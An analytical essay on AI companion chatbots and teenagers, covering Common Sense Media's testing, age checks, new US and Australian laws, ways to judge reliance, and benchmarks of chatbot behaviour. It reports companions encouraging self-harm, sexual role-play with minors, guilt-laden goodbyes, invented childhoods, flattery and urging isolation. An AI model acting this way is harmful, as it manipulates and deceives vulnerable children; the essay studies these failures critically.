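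This objection is weaker against the findings about attachment, because a teenager might type "Are you real?", "I think I might have a crush on you" or "my friends say I talk to you too much" without trying to break the chatbot. The testers still chose which conversations to have and which replies to publish, so the transcripts don't measure how often such replies occur, but they do show that a child could get them by accident.

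Products also change after testing. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors, so the report no longer describes what a 15-year-old who gives their real age would find there. Products can change during a before-and-after test too. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between July and September 2026, in which case the teen settings might not explain the differences in results. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed with each other.

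Only the company has the records to answer the question about frequency. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) told the US Senate that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty that could discourage independent research.

Common Sense Media campaigns for legislation as well as testing products. It backed bills in California and New York on the day it released the companion results. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI would support a single California ballot measure on children and AI, which Common Sense Media had written. That May it opened the Youth AI Safety Institute, which now runs its assessments and has funders including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The organisation says funders have no say over results.

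The organisation's campaign for a law gives it a reason to publish its most alarming transcripts, while its funding from AI companies gives it a reason to judge them leniently. It rated OpenAI's teen product unacceptable five months after announcing money from the OpenAI Foundation, so there is no sign of leniency in that case. The campaigning is probably the bigger concern. It doesn't make the transcripts false, but it is a good reason for groups with no bill to promote to repeat the tests.

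### The case for acting before the rates are known

Defenders of the under-18 advice can accept all this and still think the advice is right. If testers can easily get a product to encourage self-harm, a parent doesn't need to know exactly how often it does so before refusing to let a child use it. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs Brainstorm, argued for preventive action on these grounds when the results came out.

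Rare harms are also hard to measure. If testers held 1,000 ordinary conversations with a companion and saw no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 conversations in a row without a severe failure would happen about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a million teenagers each had one such conversation, up to 3,000 of them could get a dangerous reply. Waiting to know the rate would require much bigger tests than anybody has run, and children would be using the product in the meantime.

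This argument is strong for dangerous content but weaker for the bond itself, and the under-18 advice rests on both concerns. Common Sense Media objects that companions give harmful advice and engage in sexual role-play with minors, which a company could in principle fix. It also objects that companions are built to create attachment and dependency, which a company couldn't fix without making a different product.

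The tests support the first objection well. For the second, they show that companions encourage a bond, but not how that bond affects a child over months, and no study has yet tracked those effects in minors who use companions. Robb and Mann seem open to changing their minds, since they say the dangers of companions outweigh the potential "at least in their current form". If a company built a companion that passed every content test, the advice would depend almost entirely on the weaker evidence for the second objection.

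Developmental vulnerability helps fill this gap. In The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says*, Darja Djordjevic, another Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the assessment, said that chatbots cannot tell where a young person is developmentally. This is a good reason for caution with 13-year-olds, but a weaker one as teenagers approach 18.

In a June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association asked companies to build safeguards into systems that simulate human relationships, and to design them differently for adolescents than for adults. It did not advise keeping everyone under 18 away from them. The two organisations agree about most of the dangers and disagree mainly about whether a companion could ever be safe enough for a minor.

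### Who might lose from a ban

A blanket limit would take companions away from teenagers who have few other places to turn. In the Australian survey, sexually diverse teenagers and children with a disability were more likely than their peers to have used one. A 15-year-old who thinks he may be gay and lives with hostile parents can ask a companion questions he can't safely ask at home. Common Sense Media itself says that access to information matters most where adults restrict it, and gives exploring sexuality as an example.

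But these teenagers may also be at greater risk. The same report lists isolation, depression, anxiety and weak support at home among the things that make harmful use more likely. If a companion tells the boy to ignore his one worried friend, he loses more than a classmate with ten friends would. Higher use doesn't show whether he gains or loses overall.

The best reply to the access argument is that he could get the information from a helpline or a moderated forum for young people. That is a good answer where those exist and he can use them privately. Where he can't, a ban without a replacement removes a source of information, and its only benefit to him is protection from a risk that nobody has measured.

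Another objection to a single limit at 18 comes from children's rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, says that parents should guide children in line with the child's "evolving capacities". A 17-year-old can usually judge advice, notice manipulation and decide what to disclose better than a 9-year-old can, so one limit for both looks crude. In Common Sense Media's own survey, 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust a companion's advice, which is some evidence that these abilities improve with age.

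The Convention also gives children a right to protection, so it doesn't forbid an age limit. It supports phasing in access at several ages instead of one. For example, a 12-year-old might have no access to companions, a 14-year-old access with a parent's involvement, and a 17-year-old fewer restrictions. No product seems to work like this yet. When Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT's replies to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, it found no meaningful difference.

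A ban on companion apps might also just move children's conversations to standard assistants, which most children who use a chatbot socially are probably using already. In 2025 Common Sense Media suggested that a standard assistant might be a less risky choice for a teenager who wants a listener who won't judge. Seven months later, it judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health (Common Sense Media, 2025). It has since told teenagers to stay off ChatGPT altogether. Following all of this advice would leave a teenager who wants to talk to a chatbot with very few options.

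Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, think it is too late to ask whether adolescents should use general-purpose chatbots for support, because so many already do. They would rather design chatbots to lead teenagers to proven help. They criticise open-ended conversations with untested bots, but also refusals to talk and replies that only give a hotline number, responses that may protect the company better than the teenager. This aim is reasonable for assistants, which teenagers will use whatever anyone advises, but it is a weaker defence of an app built to be someone's girlfriend.

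### Whether anyone can check ages

Children can get past an age limit by lying if the only check is a request for their date of birth. Common Sense Media found that testers could easily get round the age gates on companion apps. This is a reason to improve age assurance (any method of establishing how old a user is), though some people also take it as an argument against having a limit.

One method is to estimate age from behaviour, which OpenAI says it can do. To test this, Common Sense Media's testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then acted like young adolescents. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, talked about puberty, locker combinations and middle school, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. A week may be too short for the system to classify a user, and it also has to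 avoid misclassifying adults who ask about middle school because they teach there, but a user's statement that she is 13 is about as clear a signal as it could receive.

Checks of identity documents or faces are harder to fool, but they require every adult to prove their age and someone to handle sensitive data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil liberties group, argued in a letter quoted by The Markup that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users". Teenagers could lose privacy too. A boy who hasn't told anyone he is gay may not want an app he confides in to hold a scan of his face.

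California's newest law offers a way round this. Companies must either establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A company that chooses the second option doesn't need to collect anyone's documents, but adults would have to use settings designed for children.

### What companies and lawmakers had done by December 2026

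Some companies first restricted minors' access. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors, and Nomi's maker says its app is only for adults. OpenAI kept its teenage users and changed the product instead. Lawmakers have also chosen between keeping minors out and regulating what chatbots may do with them. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does for minors |
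|---|---|---|
| Australia's industry codes | In force since 9 March 2026 | Restrict access to sexual and self-harm content, with age checks |
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | Requires reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and crisis protocols |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Requires break reminders, crisis protocols and limits on sexual content |
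| California's SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones |
| New York's S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Bans a list of companion-like behaviours |
| US GUARD Act | Bill introduced in 2025 | Would bar minors from AI companions |

Australia's codes deal with content more than companionship. A companion that avoids sex, self-harm and similar subjects can still tell a 12-year-old that it missed her. The Australian survey of children's chatbot use ended five days before the codes took effect, so repeating it could show whether use has changed since. Character.AI's withdrawal would make it hard to identify the cause of any change.

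California's SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break (Loring, 2025, *AI Regulatory Update*). The law also lets people sue if a violation injures them. The reminder will reach few children. OpenAI says under 2% of its teenage users spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

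SB 1119 goes much further. By default, it limits a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications and most long-term memory. Parents can change these settings. Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new companion and submit to an independent audit. This would make third-party assessment, which campaigners now do under assumed identities, a legal duty. The rules on memory change at 16, and parents can switch off access for children under 16.

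Of these, the federal GUARD Act comes closest to Common Sense Media's advice. It would ban minors from chatbots that simulate friendship or emotional interaction, and would require more than a typed birthday as proof of age, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?*. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it, but at the end of October 2026, Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

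New York's new law addresses the problem of children moving to assistants by covering almost any chatbot that holds an adaptive conversation, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). A chatbot talking with a minor may not claim to have human feelings, suggest that it has a personal relationship with her, flatter her, or encourage her to keep their conversations secret. It also may not bring up what she said about her personal life more than 12 hours earlier.

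Common Sense Media called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. In AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026), the industry group Tech:NYC complained about vague language and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that it isn't clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. After the 13-year-old told an AI assistant about being left out at lunch, the assistant asked the next night how lunch had gone. A kind friend would do the same, but from January that follow-up would probably break the law in New York.

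## Judging the relationship by its place in the child's life

The companion's question about how lunch went may or may not help the 13-year-old, depending on what she does at lunch the next day, which New York's law doesn't cover. She might sit with her friends and ask why they left her out, or she might eat alone and look forward to the evening's chat.

Some researchers judge a chatbot by how it affects a child's life instead of by what it says. They try to separate supportive reliance from over-reliance, though every criterion they use misclassifies some children. Supportive reliance is regular use that helps a child cope or learn and leaves her human relationships intact or stronger. Over-reliance is use that she struggles to control, or that harms her sleep, school, mood or relationships.

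### Whether the chatbot costs the child human company

Neugnot-Cerioli counts the displacement of real relationships among the most serious risks to teenagers. The obvious check is to compare how much time a child spends with people before and after she starts using a chatbot. But the right comparison is with the contact she would have had without the chatbot:

displacement = contact without the chatbot − contact with it

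Suppose a boy sees his friends for 10 hours a week in September, starts using a companion in October, and sees them for 4 hours a week in December. If his group was drifting apart and he would have been down to 5 hours without the companion, it accounts for only 1 of the 6 hours he lost. A girl who has just changed schools and also starts using a companion in October might see friends for 2 hours a week in both September and December. If she would have reached 8 hours by December without it, the companion has kept her from spending 6 more hours a week with friends, even though her contact hasn't fallen.

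Nobody can observe how a child would have spent the time without an AI companion, but a parent can get some idea by asking what the child used to do at that time of day. A chat at four in the afternoon may replace the walk home with a friend, while one at eleven at night more likely replaces sleep or videos. It also helps to notice whether the child calls anyone when the app is down.

Even a correct estimate can mislead, because less contact with other people isn't always worse for a child. If talking to a chatbot helps a boy find the courage to leave a group that humiliates him, he will spend less time with people but be better off.

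### Refuge, secure base and practice

A child can use a chatbot as a refuge from the world or as a secure base for going out into it. Neugnot-Cerioli asks whether a chatbot pulls a teenager "toward the world" or further into one shared only with the chatbot. A parent could watch for what De Freitas calls spillover into the rest of life. For example, the parent could notice whether, in the days after a long chat, the child tries things she had been avoiding.

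Sometimes a child needs a refuge. A boy whose grandfather has died might talk to a chatbot every night for a month and try nothing new. If he had gone to his aunt for comfort instead, nobody would fault her for not making him more adventurous. Exploring can also put a child at risk, as when a girl feels bold enough to meet a stranger from the internet.

A stricter test is whether skills carry over to people. Neugnot-Cerioli describes an experiment in which high-school students practised maths with a tutor based on GPT-4. They did better while they had it, but those with a standard chat interface did worse once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of doing the work largely avoided the problem. A comparable test of social skills would involve observing the child with a real person and no chatbot to consult, since a boy who handles arguments well in rehearsal may freeze when his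 friend starts to cry.

Under this test, a chatbot can get credit for progress that comes from growing up, since most 15-year-olds get better at apologising over a year. The test is also too strict for play, because a girl who makes up ghost stories with a chatbot doesn't need to learn anything from it, any more than she would from reading them.

### Secret and exclusive ties

Neugnot-Cerioli lists secrecy and exclusivity among the risks that can build up through everyday use. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a teenager who turns to a companion at 2 a.m. with a secret that feels impossible to share with another person. One such night isn't alarming, but if she takes every secret there, nobody who could step in will know what is wrong. It helps to know whether at least one person knows what troubles her most, and a parent can find that out without reading her chats. Teenagers have long kept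 diaries, and a gay boy with hostile parents has good reason to keep his conversations private.

Exclusivity sometimes starts with the companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that claimed that only they truly understood the user, and that family or friends wouldn't. Exclusivity can also come from having no one else to talk to. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. One woman told her chatbot she was sad to be venting to an AI, because she felt she had no one else. Taking the chatbot away from a child in that position would leave her with nobody, so she needs someone else to talk to first.

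### Why an hour a day is not a problem in itself

The usual threshold for problematic use comes from video games. According to the World Health Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with gaming disorder has impaired control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues or does more of it despite negative consequences. The pattern must also seriously impair some important part of the person's life, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

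The definition sets no number of hours. By analogy, a girl would meet the threshold if she kept failing to cut down her use of a chatbot, gave up football and family meals for it, and carried on even though she was falling asleep in lessons. She would not meet it by chatting for an hour and stopping when dinner is ready. The WHO still advises gamers to watch how much time they spend, particularly when gaming pushes out other activities.

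Fondness alone doesn't meet the threshold for problem use either. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend, and it would be strange to call them all problem users. *What Parents Can See* also adopts a scheme of risks that lists dependence and compulsive use separately from attachment and manipulation.

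Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that reliance becomes over-reliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy, rather than when it reaches a certain intensity. They found behaviours related to over-reliance in 63% of 114 conversations, and signs of harm in 10.5%.

By the researchers' own threshold, over-reliance looks much rarer than 63%. In 62% of the 1,711 instances they counted, users shared details of their private lives or treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". Only 22 instances, about 1%, were claims of exclusivity, remarks about not needing to talk to others, or compulsive returns. In another 87, users let the chatbot settle emotional questions, which could reduce their autonomy. However, conversations are poor evidence about compulsion, because a user who deletes the app and reinstalls it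 two days later may never mention it to the chatbot.

To test control more directly, a parent and child could agree on a week without the companion and see whether the child manages it. If she doesn't, the product may be partly to blame, since some of the companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said they needed their users. She may also just miss it, as she would miss a close friend. A child who never tries to stop will have no failed attempts to report, however much she uses it. Giving up other activities is an ambiguous sign too, because a boy might also give up football when he gets a new girlfriend.

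Persistence despite harm counts against a chatbot only if the harm comes from the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues applied this rule to their transcripts. One man told his companion chatbot that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. They counted his distress at that reply as harm from the relationship with the chatbot, but not his heartbreak over his wife.

Parents rarely get such a clear case. If a miserable 14-year-old chats until one in the morning, the chatting may be making her tired, or she may be doing it because she can't sleep. Keeping her phone out of the bedroom for two weeks would help show which. A parent also needn't wait the 12 months that a diagnosis normally requires before acting, because that is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without friends.

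### Two 15-year-olds with the same hour a day

Leah and Ben are invented 15-year-olds who each spend an hour a day with the same companion app.

Leah's best friend has repeated something Leah told her in confidence. For two weeks Leah practises what to say, with her AI companion playing the friend, and then she talks to her friend. The girls don't speak for four days, then make up. Leah keeps using the bot to prepare for other conversations she dreads. She hasn't told her parents about the bot, and when she tried to give it up for a week, she lasted two days.

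Ben talks to the bot about football and his day. Since October he has stopped answering his friends' messages. He is open about the bot, and sometimes reads his mother the funny bits. On a family holiday with no signal he hardly mentioned the bot. His marks are steady, and he says he hasn't felt this relaxed all year.

| Criterion | Leah | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact compared with life without the bot | Probably more | Probably less, unless he would have withdrawn anyway |
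| Secure base or refuge | Secure base | Refuge |
| Skills carry over to people | Yes, at least once | No sign of it |
| Can stop | Not easily | Yes |
| Continues despite harm | No clear harm | Yes, if the bot is costing him his friends |
| Secret or exclusive | Secret, but not exclusive | Open, but increasingly exclusive |

Ben seems to be more of a concern than Leah, although a parent who checked only for secrecy and trouble stopping would worry about her and not him. Secrecy and lost control matter mainly because they can lead to harm or hide it. So far Leah has come to no harm, while Ben may already be losing his friends. Still, Leah benefits from the bot and struggles to put it down, so she fits the definitions of both supportive reliance and over-reliance. She will lose most of the benefit if she starts rehearsing conversations instead of having them.

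Neither Leah nor Ben meets the threshold borrowed from gaming. Leah has lost some control over her use of the bot, but it hasn't displaced the rest of her life. Ben has neglected his friendships, but he can stop using the bot when he likes. A test for compulsion will miss a child who contentedly prefers a chatbot to his friends.

How we judge Ben's use of the bot depends on why he stopped answering his friends. Suppose one of them posted a humiliating video of him in September, before he had the app. He would then have gone quiet in October anyway, and the bot gave him some company without displacing anything. But without the bot, he might by February have become lonely enough to reply to the one friend who apologised. His mother would learn more by asking what happened in September than by timing his chats.

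### Reciprocity and deception

Some objections to these bonds apply however well the child is doing. One is that a chatbot has no needs for the user to meet, as Smith and colleagues point out. Fu and Zhao draw on the ethics of care, especially the philosopher Nel Noddings's account, in which a carer attends to what another person really needs and acts on it, and the other person's response completes the exchange. They consider AI unusual because it responds almost as fully as a human but without subjective care. They call a teenager's bond with it "psychologically real and ethically asymmetric".

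No bond with a chatbot is fully reciprocal, so this standard can't distinguish Leah from Ben. It is also a very demanding standard for a single relationship. A boy who visits a grandmother who no longer recognises him gets little back, but few people would say he should stop. Reciprocity makes more sense as a standard for all of a child's relationships taken together. Leah still has a friend whose side of the story she has to hear, while Ben has fewer people who ask anything of him.

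Freedom from deception is harder to apply than it sounds, because most children already know that a chatbot is a program but can still feel guilty when it claims to be hurt. Millum (2014) makes a helpful distinction in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, although he is writing about how adults treat children. He argues that changing what someone wants isn't wrong in itself, but that some methods of doing it are. It is fine to put a man off whisky by explaining the cancer risk, but not by hypnotising him without his consent. Millum adds that older children can partly think for themselves, which may be a reason not to manipulate them.

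On this view, a bot may remind Ben that he has an exam the morning after a party, but it should not tell him that it would be lonely if he went. Either reply might keep him at home, but the second would do so by making him feel responsible for a feeling the bot has given him no good reason to believe it has.

### Whether a child can endorse the habit on reflection

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, gives more weight to the user's own view: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic wants Claude to give emotional support to people who rely on it for that, while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support. Users of Anthropic's own app must be over 18, so the standard seems to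 be mainly for adults, though the company accepts that Claude may still talk to minors.

Adults can often judge a new habit by values they formed before it began. A 15-year-old is still forming his values, partly through the conversations he would have to judge. If Ben's mother asked whether he was happy with how he spends his evenings, he would say yes, because the bot is relaxing and his friends were hard work. He may be right about his friends, but he may also find them hard work because he has spent months talking to a bot that is never in a bad mood.

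Asking Ben as an adult doesn't solve the problem, because the path he takes will help form the person who judges it. At 25, he might be content with few friends and glad he stayed with the bot, but if he had gone back to his friends at 15, he might be just as glad of that. The 20-year-old who said that her AI companion had taught her what love is may already be judging it by standards she learned from it.

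Courts face a similar difficulty when they decide what is in a child's best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* distinguishes between what the child would choose under hypothetical conditions, such as being mature and well informed, and what is in fact best for him, whatever he would choose. Applying the first meaning requires imagining a mature Ben without assuming how he matured. The second avoids that problem but requires someone else to decide what is good for him.

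Parents shape what their children want all the time, so it can't be enough to object that the bot has shaped what Ben wants. Millum argues that parents who brainwashed a child would wrong her by damaging her capacity to think for herself, rather than by changing her preferences. That suggests a more practical test, which is whether Ben could still change his mind. If he hasn't seen his friends since October, he can't fairly compare them with the bot. His approval would mean more after a few weeks of spending time with both. Leah's approval already means more because she has had both all along.

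### Keeping a child's future open

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices before a child can make them. This seems to avoid the problem of the two 25-year-old Bens, because nobody has to predict which life he would endorse as long as he reaches adulthood able to choose between them.

Millum argues that a child's right to an open future gives less guidance than it appears to. If it means keeping as many options open as possible, it implausibly implies that a mother who takes a job in another city violates her son's rights if his new school has no music lessons. If it means keeping a reasonable range of options open, we need a separate argument for which options are reasonable. An hour a day with a chatbot and an hour a day of piano both take up 365 hours a year in which a child could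 have learned something else.

The idea is more helpful with skills that almost any life requires. Millum notes that some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood, and that a shy child benefits from practising social skills even if she would rather not. Ben might be happy with a solitary life at 25, but if he had never learned to repair a friendship, he would have had much less choice about it. Nobody has shown that this skill is very hard to learn later, so the argument supports making sure Ben gets some practice with people, not banning the hour he spends with the bot.

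### Feeling better and growing more capable

Most experiments on chatbots and loneliness measure how people feel, which is one way to judge a child's well-being. The experts whom Neugnot-Cerioli consulted preferred to think of well-being as a teenager's capacity to do the work of adolescence, such as learning social norms from real and sometimes harsh feedback, tolerating frustration, and thinking independently.

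The choice of measure changes which of the two 15-year-olds appears to be doing better. Leah was anxious for the two weeks before her conversation and miserable for four days after it, while Ben was relaxed throughout. A researcher who asked them to rate their mood every evening would conclude that Ben was doing better, but one who watched how they each handled their next quarrel would probably favour Leah.

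Capacity can't be all that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a child with a terminal illness who will not live to adulthood. She still has an interest in avoiding suffering and enjoying her life, even though nothing she learns will be of use to her as an adult. If a chatbot makes her nights in hospital less frightening, it benefits her.

Children have present interests as well as future ones. The encyclopedia cites work by the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Sarah Hannan on the goods of childhood, which some people use to argue that childhood has a value of its own that adulthood lacks. A 9-year-old who invents a silly kingdom with a chatbot may be enjoying one of these goods, whether or not it teaches her anything.

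This helps Ben's case less than it might seem to. If childhood has goods of its own, messing about with friends at 15 is surely one of them, and he is missing it now, whatever kind of adult he becomes. So there is reason to worry about him even though we can't yet predict his adult social skills from any study of teenage companion users.

Neugnot-Cerioli recommends considering both how teenagers feel and how they are developing. The weight each deserves probably changes over time. If Ben withdrew because of a humiliating video, relief matters a lot in October, and he may not be able to face his friends without it. If he is still relaxed in February and still hasn't answered anyone, his good mood is less reassuring, because it may be part of the reason he hasn't replied.

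## Judging the relationship by how the system behaves

The company behind Ben's bot doesn't know whether he stopped answering his friends because of the bot or because of a humiliating video. It does control how the bot writes to him. Some researchers therefore judge a chatbot by its replies instead of by what happens in the child's life, which lets a company test a product before any child uses it. But a reply that helps Leah prepare for a hard conversation may help Ben avoid one.

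### The iRAISE framework

One scheme for judging replies to teenagers comes from iRAISE, an international coalition on children and AI. As Neugnot-Cerioli describes it, the work started from questions that AI companies were already asking, such as how human a chatbot's persona should be and when it should refuse a request. Experts on adolescence, mental health and children's rights then helped to identify the cues that make a chatbot feel like a tool or like a companion. The final version sorts these cues into three families:

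- Anthropomorphic cues make the chatbot seem like a person, for example by claiming sadness or a physical sensation.
- Interactional cues concern how the chatbot conducts the conversation, including whether it flatters the teenager or helps her think.
- Relational cues give the chatbot a place among the teenager's relationships, for example as a loyal friend.

An earlier draft put supportive tone, agreement and flattery in one category, which proved too broad to audit. Suppose a boy writes that his coach hates him. A chatbot could reply that practice sounds rough (support), that the coach clearly does hate him (agreement), or that he is obviously the best player on the team (flattery). It could also ask what the coach said, which lets the boy judge the situation himself. Scoring all four replies as "warm" would hide these differences.

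Raters place each cue on a scale from low to high intensity instead of calling a reply safe or unsafe. The same cue may be acceptable in a maths lesson and inappropriate in a late-night talk about a break-up. Neugnot-Cerioli leaves the full definitions and the rating method to a separate publication on emotional reliance, so a company can learn from the synthesis which way each scale runs, but not where one level ends and the next begins. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which co-leads iRAISE, announced a different report in June, on how generative AI affects children's development.

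### The jealous friend

The workshop's main example is the teenager with the jealous best friend. Both replies suggest the same words for her to say and tell her to set a clear boundary if the jealousy continues. The table shows what the warmer reply adds. Neugnot-Cerioli doesn't assign the phrases to the final three families, so the middle column is approximate.

| Warmer reply | Kind of cue | Cooler reply |
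|---|---|---|
| "I'm really sorry, that hurts" | Anthropomorphic | No expression of feeling |
| "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" | Anthropomorphic | No personal history |
| "I'm here with you" | Relational | No promise of company |
| "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send" | Interactional | Suggests talking to a trusted adult if she feels stuck |

The invented past is the easiest to condemn, because it is false and makes the advice sound as though it comes from experience. The difference in the last row changes the advice itself. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that both replies point towards trusted support, but only the cooler one mentions an adult, and the warmer one tells the girl to come back to the chatbot. Workshop participants consistently saw the warmer style as riskier, but they may have been reacting to the missing adult as much as to the warmth.

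A fairer comparison would include a third reply, such as this hypothetical one: "That sounds horrible, especially from your best friend. Talk to her when you're both calm. If you get stuck, who could you go over it with?" This reply is warm, but it doesn't pretend to have had a childhood, and it encourages her to turn to someone else. If teenagers liked it as much as the warmer reply and followed its advice more often, a company would have little excuse for letting its companion make up a childhood.

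### Seven limits and the questions left open

Workshop participants agreed on seven limits for chatbots talking with under-18s. They thought the risks of crossing these limits were high, and that any benefits were weak or available in other ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Limit | Something that would break it |
|---|---|
| No romance or sexualisation, even in role-play | Playing a 15-year-old's boyfriend because she asked |
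| No emotional over-reliance or exclusivity | "Nobody gets you like I do" |
| No ambiguity about being an AI | "I thought about you on my walk" |
| No systematic agreement | Taking her side in every quarrel for a month |
| Caution when context is thin | Telling her to drop a friend after reading one message |
| Firm handling of high-risk topics | Promising to keep her self-harm secret |
| No engagement traps | "Going already? I'll be so lonely" |

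A tester could catch the lonely goodbye in a single reply. Systematic agreement is harder to catch because the girl is sometimes in the right, so each reply may be reasonable on its own. With more context, such as a memory of last month's quarrels, a chatbot can give more careful advice about a new one, but that memory also makes it feel more like a friend.

Participants didn't agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, or on whether it should be allowed to say "I want to help", which implies an intention. They also left open whether a fictional character can claim physical sensations. Presumably a dragon in a story can complain of the cold, but the answer may be different for a character that a lonely teenager treats as her boyfriend.

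The scope of the standards is also unsettled. Neugnot-Cerioli asks whether they should cover only products made for teenagers, or also general-purpose assistants and companion apps. Since many teenagers confide in general-purpose assistants, a standard limited to teen products would miss many of the conversations that prompted it. Protections might also need to vary by developmental stage, but workshop participants didn't settle how.

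### Three views of warmth

De Freitas thinks attachment to a companion can be beneficial, so he wants designers to preserve consistent availability, validation and empathic responses. He would remove things that make the bond insecure, such as abrupt updates and inconsistent responses in a crisis. He would also remove simulated distress, appeals to guilt and scenes in which a character physically stops the user from leaving, because these exploit the user's urge to give care.

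Namvarpour and colleagues, the Drexel researchers who studied teenagers' Reddit posts, argue that designers shouldn't assume a teenager has reliable parents or friends to go back to, and that an impersonal refusal could deepen her isolation. Under their framework, CARE, a chatbot should express empathy while being honest that it is a machine. In one of their examples, a chatbot encourages a student by telling her that continuing with a difficult assignment showed persistence, without claiming to be proud of her.

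CARE also includes "ease of exit". A chatbot could bring a conversation to a natural close, or save a story so that leaving doesn't spoil it, much as video games let players save before they stop. Other suggestions include light reminders of life offline and optional support groups with other teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues drew these ideas from the teenagers' posts and earlier design research, but haven't tested whether a chatbot built this way would help those teenagers.

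All three proposals would get rid of the lonely goodbye, but they conflict over validation and availability. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted worried about unconditional validation and chatbots that are "always there", while De Freitas wants to keep two similar features.

Separating feelings from conclusions resolves part of the conflict over validation. A chatbot can accept that a friend's jealousy hurts a child without agreeing that the friend is controlling. The conflict over availability is harder, because a chatbot that always answers may help a girl who panics at three in the morning but may also replace a text to a friend in the afternoon. A rule about the chatbot's tone can't resolve this, because it would apply equally to both conversations.

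Memory causes a similar problem. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a study in which users felt valued when a chatbot remembered a health complaint and asked about it later. The assistant did much the same when it asked the 13-year-old how lunch went. Neugnot-Cerioli lists memory among the features that experts consider high-stakes, and New York's law will restrict it from January. A better rule might consider where the follow-up directs the child's attention. "Did you get a chance to talk to them?" and "I've been worrying about you all day" use the same memory, but the first question directs her attention to her friends.

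### How researchers measure these cues

Researchers count such cues by having one language model play the user and others label the replies. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for 14 behaviours, including claims to have feelings, a body or a relationship with the user. They wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot liked doing as a child, and adapted each to eight scenarios, which gave 960 conversations of five exchanges for each chatbot. Three models labelled the replies, and a behaviour counted if at least two of them detected it, except for first-person pronouns, which were counted by software.

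For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test that sent only one message would have missed them. A chatbot that had just made a human-like remark was more likely to make another in its next reply. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The four models tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current products, but the pattern is a good reason to test whole conversations.

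Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they counted affect people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults, with an average age of 36, to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with either a version of Google's Gemini that showed many of the behaviours or one that showed few. The first group rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4 out of 5 on average, and the second at 3.25. The count therefore predicts how human a chatbot seems to adults, but it may not predict how attached they become. The two versions also differed in every category of behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether an invented childhood matters more than a sympathetic phrase.

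### What recent models do

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It covers 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges with ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Half of the simulated users were 13 to 17 years old and half were adults. Each behaviour has 60 conversations, one for each combination of three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. The counts below, for four behaviours, are calculated from the published percentages.

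| Behaviour | Conversations that avoided it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to return or keep talking | 1 |
| Pet names and terms of endearment | 8 |
| Encouraging social isolation | 14 |
| Excessive flattery and praise | 22 |

These results are bad, but they don't show how often a teenager would meet the behaviours in ordinary use, because the simulated user had a description of what would count as a failure and instructions to persist. When experts reviewed 86 of the conversations, they judged the pressure on the model to be significant or extreme in 71%. The first row may also include harmless remarks, such as "let me know how it goes", which invites the user back but is also something a good teacher would say.

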